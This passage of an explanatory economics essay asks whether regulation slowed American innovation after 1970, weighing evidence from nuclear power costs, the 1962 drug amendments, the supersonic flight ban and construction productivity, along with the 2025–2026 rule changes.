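Regulation can also prompt invention. Michael Porter, a Harvard professor of business strategy, and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find better methods. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. For example, a factory that must cut its waste may discover that it was throwing away useful material.

Regulation can change what people invent. French firms above the threshold shifted their patents toward machines that save labor, and Hanson's summary of Hall includes the complaint that inventors turned to energy efficiency because regulation discouraged using more energy. But a company that moves three of its ten engineers to pollution control will produce more inventions there and probably fewer elsewhere. The rule leaves the company better off only if its managers had overlooked a profitable improvement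 until the law made them look. That surely happens sometimes, but it is a weak basis for expecting regulation to raise growth overall.

Productivity statistics also include most of the cost of regulation but little of the benefit. If a power station installs a filter, it uses more capital and labor to make the same electricity, so measured TFP falls. People living nearby may have fewer heart attacks and live longer, but GDP doesn't include that gain, just as it didn't include the lives that clean water saved before 1950. Some of the measured slowdown may therefore come from spending on health improvements that people wanted. A Star Tribune editorial that called government the biggest danger to innovation still approved of strict drug testing and emission controls.

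Safety rules don't always make people safer, though. Cochrane points out that nuclear power has killed far fewer people than fossil fuels have through air pollution alone, so rules that block new reactors may increase deaths as well as reduce output. Each rule's effect on health has to be assessed separately.

### The same slowdown under different laws

The slowdown also reached Western Europe and East Asia, where laws differ greatly from America's. Business turnover has declined in much of the world, according to AcaWiki's *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*. A particular American statute can't explain such widespread declines.

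Hanson replies that countries' rules differ less than they seem to. Cochrane quotes his examples, which include other governments copying American controls on radio frequencies and aircraft, and health authorities around the world adopting similar measures against COVID-19 within weeks. Hanson suspects that officials fear being blamed for a failure more if they have acted differently from everyone else. His argument is plausible for aircraft, which manufacturers need to sell across borders, but less so for labor and building laws, which still differ greatly between countries. If rising wealth leads people to demand protection, as the Niskanen Center's account suggests, rich countries could also have tightened their rules at about the same time without copying each other.

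Either version could explain why the slowdown was so widespread, but both make the claim harder to test. If every rich country regulated in the same way, researchers can't use one of them to estimate how fast innovation would have gone without the rules. They are mostly left to compare industries, or the periods before and after a rule changed.

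## Regulation tested in four industries

Economy-wide estimates don't separate the effects of regulation from those of everything else that changed around 1970. Single industries allow a sharper test, because researchers can often date the main rule and count what the industry produced before and after it. Critics of regulation cite nuclear power, medicines, supersonic airliners and construction, and all four did badly once the rules tightened. It is hard to work out how they would have done without the rules.

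### Nuclear power

American nuclear regulation tightened in many small steps. Regulators had issued 21 guides on which designs and construction methods they would accept by 1971, and 143 by 1978, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), an article from IFP, a Washington think tank. A court also ordered an environmental review of every plant. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the safety changes that followed added an estimated 10 percent to a new plant's labor cost and 15 percent to its materials cost.

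Analysts compare reactors by overnight cost, the cost of building a plant excluding interest during construction. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American overnight costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for the most expensive later plants. Construction took about three to five years in the 1960s, but typically 12 to 17 years for the same types of reactor by the late 1970s.

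Much of the damage came from changing the rules while plants were under construction. If a new rule requires an extra pipe through a concrete wall, the change costs far more after workers have poured the wall than while it is still a drawing. Paperwork also slowed construction. At an ordinary power station, a crew that finds two parts in each other's way moves one of them. At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, the crew had to record the problem and wait days or weeks for an engineer to approve a new drawing, and this happened thousands of times. These practices continued after the 1970s. In 2009 regulators made Westinghouse redesign a reactor building to withstand a plane crash, seven years after the company had applied for approval.

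IFP cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176 percent rise in nuclear plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to new regulation. The Cato Institute reports that costs rose by 190 percent across 48 American reactors finished before the Three Mile Island accident. Together, these figures suggest that regulation explains nearly all of the early increase, though they may cover different plants, and the cost of a rule is hard to separate from the cost of handling it badly.

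The most detailed breakdown of nuclear construction costs is *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues at MIT. They first checked whether builders got better with practice, and found no improvement. Costs rose within each of the four most common American designs, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest. Across the industry, costs more than doubled each time total capacity doubled.

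The team then split the cost of one standard design into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the cost increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Since the design hadn't changed, the extra money went on organizing the work. A 1988 government cost database attributed the increase to the growth of safety rules and the rework they caused, but also to poor planning and low morale. The 72 percent is therefore not an estimate of what regulation cost, although people sometimes read it that way.

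Eash-Gates and colleagues did estimate the effect of safety rules on one part of the plant, the containment building, a steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017:

| Cause | Approximate share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Redesign by engineers | 30% |
| Safety inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work | 30% |
| Crews becoming less productive for other reasons | 40% |

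IFP applies the 30 percent for safety interruptions to whole plants. That goes too far, because the building accounted for only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. For the building itself, 30 percent is probably too low, because safety was one of the engineers' reasons for the redesign and constant rule changes may have hurt morale.

Bad management clearly mattered too. In one survey, nuclear construction workers lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, and another 8 to overcrowding and interference from other crews. The amount of material workers installed per hour also fell in construction as a whole, by about 14 percent, but it fell five to six times as quickly at nuclear plants.

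Some nuclear builders managed far better than others under the same federal rules. The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida, one of the last of its generation, took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. Some plants built under those rules cost more than three times as much.

#### The same reactors abroad

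If American rules caused the problem, reactors should have stayed cheaper elsewhere. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared 349 reactors in seven countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). Costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell continuously. The researchers concluded that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to get more expensive. South Korea started with large foreign designs that already worked, and a single utility builds and runs all of its reactors.

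Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) read the same data differently in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*. Costs generally rose from the 1970s onward in six of the seven countries. They appear to have fallen in the modern era only in South Korea, where the figures come from the utility and have not been independently audited. The French figures also left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs.

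Koomey and his coauthors mainly object that overnight cost ignores interest. If a company spends evenly throughout construction and borrows at 8 percent, interest adds roughly 23 percent to the bill for a plant that takes five years to build, and roughly 84 percent for one that takes fourteen. Leaving interest out therefore hides much of the cost of delay. Koomey and his coauthors are skeptical of nuclear power, but their criticism strengthens the case against regulation, because delay is one of the main ways rules raise costs.

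Their other evidence weakens that case. Forty percent of American nuclear cancellations came before Three Mile Island, when growth in electricity demand was already slowing. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, found that costs in seven countries went from falling quickly to rising quickly in the late 1960s and 1970s. American rules can't directly explain a change in Japan or West Germany, although regulators there may have copied them.

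Regulation very likely explains much of why American reactors became so much more expensive than French ones. It explains less of the cost increase that nearly every country shared, which may come from building huge, complicated plants one at a time on site. In either case, innovation suffered badly, because no American plant started construction between the Three Mile Island accident and 2009, and engineers had few chances to try out new designs.

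### Medicines

Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found within 180 days that the company hadn't shown it to be safe. The 1962 drug amendments removed the deadline and required every new drug to have FDA approval as both safe and effective. They also gave the agency control over how companies test drugs on people. Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe, although the FDA had kept it off the American market under the old law.

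The economist Sam Peltzman counted new chemical entities, drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, reported these averages:

| Years | New chemical entities a year |
|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39.0 |
| 1955–58 | 42.0 |
| 1959–62 | 43.5 |
| 1963–66 | 17.0 |
| 1967–70 | 15.3 |

To test whether the 1962 amendments had caused the drop in new drugs, Peltzman modeled how many new drugs companies would want to launch, based on the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. He fitted the model to 1948–62 and projected it forward. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than companies actually launched. He attributed the whole drop to the amendments.

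Peltzman's model estimates four coefficients from only 15 yearly observations. Launches had also fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 in 1962, before the law took effect. The model treats the 1962 figure as the low point of a cycle and predicts a recovery. If that recovery would not have happened, 16 drugs a year should be compared with 27 instead of 41, which makes the fall about 40 percent instead of 60.

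British data offer an independent check. In 1960–61 American companies launched 1.13 new drugs for every one launched in Britain, and in 1966–71 they launched only 0.52. If everything else that changed affected launches in both countries equally, the amendments cut American launches by a little over half. Britain began checking the safety of new drugs in 1964 but didn't require proof that they worked until the 1970s, so the difference mostly reflects the American requirement to prove effectiveness.

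Peltzman tested whether the drugs lost to the fall in launches would have been useful by estimating how much patients valued new drugs before and after 1962. He found that patients lost far more from missing effective drugs than they saved by avoiding ineffective ones. The net loss was like a 5 to 10 percent tax on all drug purchases. He left out safety, so the estimate doesn't include any harm that stricter testing prevented.

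Regulation also changed who develops drugs. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon judged it a major reason for rising research costs and found that innovation had become concentrated in large multinational firms. In a 1978 study with Lacy Thomas, they found that the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain over the 1960s. On that comparison, American rules roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug, while factors common to both countries roughly tripled it.

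#### Eroom's law

The fall in research productivity continued long after the 1960s. According to Jack Scannell, an analyst of the drug industry, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell roughly a hundredfold in the sixty years to 2010, after inflation. Scannell and his colleagues called the trend "Eroom's law", which is Moore's law spelled backward, because the number halved about every nine years while computer chips kept getting better. They suggested four main causes in 2012:

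- New drugs have to beat old ones. Scannell called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because a new song would struggle if everyone could get the Beatles' whole catalog for free. An effective old drug whose patent has expired costs very little, and few patients need a replacement.
- Regulators become more cautious. Each drug scandal leads to stricter rules, and governments rarely relax them afterward.
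- Companies throw money at the problem. They add staff and projects in the hope of reaching the market first, which raises spending more than it raises results.
- Researchers rely too much on brute force. They test huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, although a molecule that works in the test tube often fails in patients.

Scannell and his colleagues didn't estimate how much each cause contributed, but the pattern over time suggests that the 1962 law played a minor part. A single law should cause a sudden drop, but drugs per dollar fell at a similar rate in every decade. Peltzman found that launches fell from 41.5 a year to 16.1, a factor of about 2.6. A hundredfold fall would take about five successive drops of that size. Regulators could still have contributed more than the 1962 law alone did, since they kept asking for larger and longer trials after the 1960s.

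The trend appears to have stopped around 2010. In *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*, Galkina Cleary, Jackson and colleagues (2023) counted 356 drugs approved by the FDA from 2010 to 2019, about 36 a year. That is more than twice Peltzman's figure for 1963–70 and not far below the figure for the 1950s, although the two counts use somewhat different definitions. *The endless frontier?*, a 2020 study of drug research, also reports rising productivity. It attributes the rise partly to the use in cancer research of biomarkers, measurable signs that a patient is likely to respond to a drug.

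This recovery weakens the view that the 1962 amendments are the main obstacle, because they were still in force. But it doesn't rule out that regulation slowed drug development. Since the 1990s the FDA has created faster approval routes for drugs that treat serious diseases, and it often accepts smaller trials for rare diseases and cancers, where many of the new approvals are. Because the science improved over the same period, the approval counts can't show how much of the recovery came from more flexible rules.

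The Covid-19 vaccines are the most striking case of faster approval. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later study by the economist Casey Mulligan, estimates that approving them quickly in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. But governments also paid for much of the development and ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so the FDA's speed was only part of the reason for those benefits. Mulligan also found that deregulation can reduce innovation. When the FDA made it easier to sell generic copies after 2017, drug prices fell, which made inventing new drugs less profitable, though patients still gained overall.

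### Supersonic aircraft

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. A supersonic plane creates shock waves that merge and reach the ground as a loud boom. In 1964 the government had subjected Oklahoma City to more than 1,200 booms over six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could never get used to them. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that researchers at the time couldn't identify an acceptable level of boom, so the agency banned the speed instead of limiting the noise.

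The rival explanation is fuel. For a plane in steady flight:

fuel per passenger per mile ∝ weight per passenger ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio × engine efficiency)

The lift-to-drag ratio measures how much weight the wings carry for each unit of air resistance. It falls sharply above the speed of sound, because the shock waves themselves cause drag. These are approximate figures for Concorde and an early Boeing 747:

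| | Concorde | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff weight per passenger | 1.85 tons | 0.9 tons |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7 | 17 |
| Engine efficiency | 40% | 30% |

With these numbers, the formula gives 0.66 for Concorde and 0.18 for the 747, so Concorde burned between three and four times as much fuel per passenger. Its engines were more efficient than the 747's, but its higher drag and greater weight per seat more than cancelled that advantage. Better engines alone couldn't have closed the gap.

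The order of events also suggests that fuel and cost mattered more than the ban. Congress stopped paying for Boeing's planned supersonic airliner in 1971. In January 1973, before the ban took effect, Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde, and oil prices jumped later that year. The ban never applied over the ocean, where Concorde flew for 27 years, yet only 14 Concordes entered airline service. The Soviet Union let its supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, fly passengers over land, but dropped the service after about seven months, partly because the plane was unreliable.

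The ban removed the best domestic routes, such as New York to Los Angeles. With fewer routes, manufacturers could expect to sell fewer planes and would have had to recover more of the development cost from each one. The ban probably did the most damage to research. Because it limited speed and not noise, companies had little reason to design a quieter supersonic plane. That loss is hard to measure, since it consists of planes that nobody designed. If the FAA had set a noise limit in 1973 instead, manufacturers might have spent fifty years trying to meet it, though fuel costs would still have been a problem.

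### Construction

Construction is much larger than the other three industries, and its record is worse. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2023), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, found that output per worker rose until the late 1960s and then began a long decline. By 2020 it was about 40 percent lower than in 1970, while productivity in the rest of the economy had grown a great deal.

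A fall that large looks like a measurement error, so Goolsbee and Syverson checked for one. If official statistics overstate how fast building prices rise, perhaps because they miss improvements in quality, they will understate how much builders produce. To avoid relying on prices, the economists counted houses and square feet built per worker, and those measures were also flat or falling. They also found that builders were turning materials into finished buildings less efficiently than before, and that the most productive states weren't gaining a larger share of the work, as efficient producers do in most industries.

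Goolsbee and Syverson left the cause open. Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser and colleagues proposed one in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (2024). They found that the number of homes built per construction worker changed little between 1900 and 1940, rose rapidly until 1970 and then fell steeply. The rise shows that home building can become more efficient. After the Second World War, Levitt & Sons built more than 17,000 houses on Long Island by dividing the job into about 26 steps and sending specialized crews from house to house.

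They argue that local land-use rules, which became much stricter from about 1970, ended this by limiting the size of projects. If neighbors must approve every development, developments will be small, and small developments support small builders. Suppose a factory for prefabricated walls costs $5 million. That is $5,000 a house for a builder of 1,000 houses but $500,000 a house for a builder of ten, so the small builder keeps putting up walls by hand. The French rules that discourage firms from growing past 49 workers work in a similar way.

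The size of building companies helps distinguish this explanation from others. A limit on project size should leave many small firms, while a rule that only keeps newcomers out, such as an expensive license, should leave a few large ones. American builders are mostly small. D'Amico and his coauthors also found that firms with 500 or more workers build about four times as many homes per worker as firms with fewer than 20, and that builders are smaller and less productive where land-use rules are stricter.

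The fourfold gap probably exaggerates what bigger firms would achieve everywhere. Large builders tend to work on cheap, flat land at the edge of cities, where construction is easier. Strictly regulated places are often old, crowded cities, where construction would be slow under any rules.

A bigger problem is that construction has also done poorly in highways and power stations, which have little to do with zoning. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated in 2017 that construction productivity worldwide had grown by about 1 percent a year over two decades, compared with 2.8 percent for the whole economy. American land-use rules can't explain that. Construction is hard to automate in any country because every site is different, the weather interrupts work, and dozens of subcontractors have to coordinate. But those difficulties existed before 1970 too, when American builders were improving quickly.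 Land-use rules are the best available explanation for why American house building in particular went backward.

Goolsbee and Syverson calculated that if construction productivity had grown by 1 percent a year since 1970, productivity in the whole economy would have grown about 0.18 percentage points a year faster. That is roughly an eighth of the slowdown in American productivity growth after 1970, which was about 1.4 points by Gordon's figures. Land-use rules would account for that whole eighth only if they caused all of construction's weak productivity growth.

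### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

Recent changes to American rules on nuclear power and supersonic flight are the closest thing to an experiment on whether regulation held these industries back. Removing the old rules should lead to more reactors and faster planes if those rules were the main obstacle, but will have little effect if the obstacle was cost.

On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license reactors faster. The agency has since proposed a great deal and finished much less:

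- In July 2026 it proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing that runs to 553 pages, as Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported.
- In September it proposed further changes to licensing and oversight, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.
- On October 22 it finalized its first major change to reactor rules under the order. Companies can now support their applications with data from test reactors that the energy and defense departments have already authorized, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). They must still show that the commercial plant is safe and explain how it differs from the test reactor.
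- On November 12 it announced that its independent committee of safety experts would concentrate on new designs and serious safety questions, as reported in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

The October rule was due to take effect around the end of November 2026, so it can't yet have affected the cost of any finished plant. Shorter reviews would be the earliest sign of success, but they wouldn't show that plants had become cheaper to build. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that most of the cost increase came from work on the building site, which a faster license does little to change. Shorter reviews could also raise costs if builders discover design problems after they have started pouring concrete. Keeping the rules stable would probably help more than speeding up reviews.

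A rush of new reactor orders would also be hard to interpret, because data centers are raising demand for electricity, which would make reactors more attractive under any rules. Construction cost per kilowatt is a better test, especially whether it falls from one plant to the next, which it did not do in the 1970s.

The change for supersonic aircraft is simpler, but it has moved more slowly than planned. PolicyRisk's *US Paves Way for Supersonic Jets to Zoom Over Land Again* reports that an order of June 6, 2025 gave the FAA 180 days to lift the ban. The agency took more than a year and published only a proposal. It would replace the speed limit with a noise limit, capping the pressure of a boom at the ground at 0.11 pounds per square foot. The public could comment until August 17, 2026, and the FAA aims to finish the rule by mid-2027, AIN (2026) reports. The FAA has yet to propose noise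 limits for takeoff and landing, and it doesn't expect manufacturers to apply for approval of an airliner before then.

In August 2026 the FAA created a quicker environmental review for test flights, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The House passed a bill on supersonic flight in March, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig expected the bill's sponsors to push for a final vote before the end of the year.

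Manufacturers plan to meet the noise limit with a technique called Mach cutoff, which the company Boom Supersonic demonstrated in a test flight in February 2025. Sound travels at about 295 meters a second in the cold air where airliners cruise and at about 340 near the ground. As a shock wave descends into warmer air it speeds up and bends upward. If the plane is flying slower than sound travels near the ground, the wave turns around before it lands:

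highest quiet speed ≈ 340 ÷ 295 ≈ 1.15 times the speed of sound

Wind and weather can raise or lower this limit. Airliners now cruise at about 0.85 times the speed of sound, so a plane at the limit would fly about 35 percent faster and save a little over an hour on a 2,500-mile flight across the United States. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound. Under the proposed rule, planes still couldn't fly that fast over the United States unless designers find another way to silence the boom. NASA is testing a plane shaped to turn the boom into a soft thump.

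The old ban was still in force in late 2026, so the experiment with supersonic flight had barely begun. If airlines order few planes after the ban ends, fuel will look like the real obstacle. If they order many, that will show the ban was holding back a viable business, though perhaps one that became viable only with modern engines.

### Which industries support the claim

| Industry | Main rule | What happened | Strongest rival explanation | Support for blaming regulation |
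|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 1962 drug amendments | New drugs fell from 41.5 to 16.1 a year | Research became less productive in Britain too | Strong for the 1960s, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear power | Safety rules and reviews of the 1970s | Overnight cost rose about elevenfold | Poor site management, and rising costs abroad | Fairly strong for the gap between America and other countries |
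| Construction | Local land-use rules, stricter from about 1970 | Output per worker fell about 40 percent by 2020 | Weak productivity in projects that zoning hardly touches | Moderate for houses, weak for everything else |
| Supersonic aircraft | 1973 ban on flight over land | No supersonic airline routes across the United States | Fuel use, and airlines that had already lost interest | Weak |

The evidence that regulation slowed innovation is strongest for medicines, because the rule has one date and Britain provides a comparison. Even there, the 1978 study suggests that research would have become about three times less productive without the American law. The evidence is next strongest for nuclear power. Engineers can trace how a rule change halfway through a project raises its cost, but nobody has worked out what share of a whole plant's cost comes from such changes. The evidence is weakest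 for supersonic flight, which Thiel's firm put near the center of its complaint.
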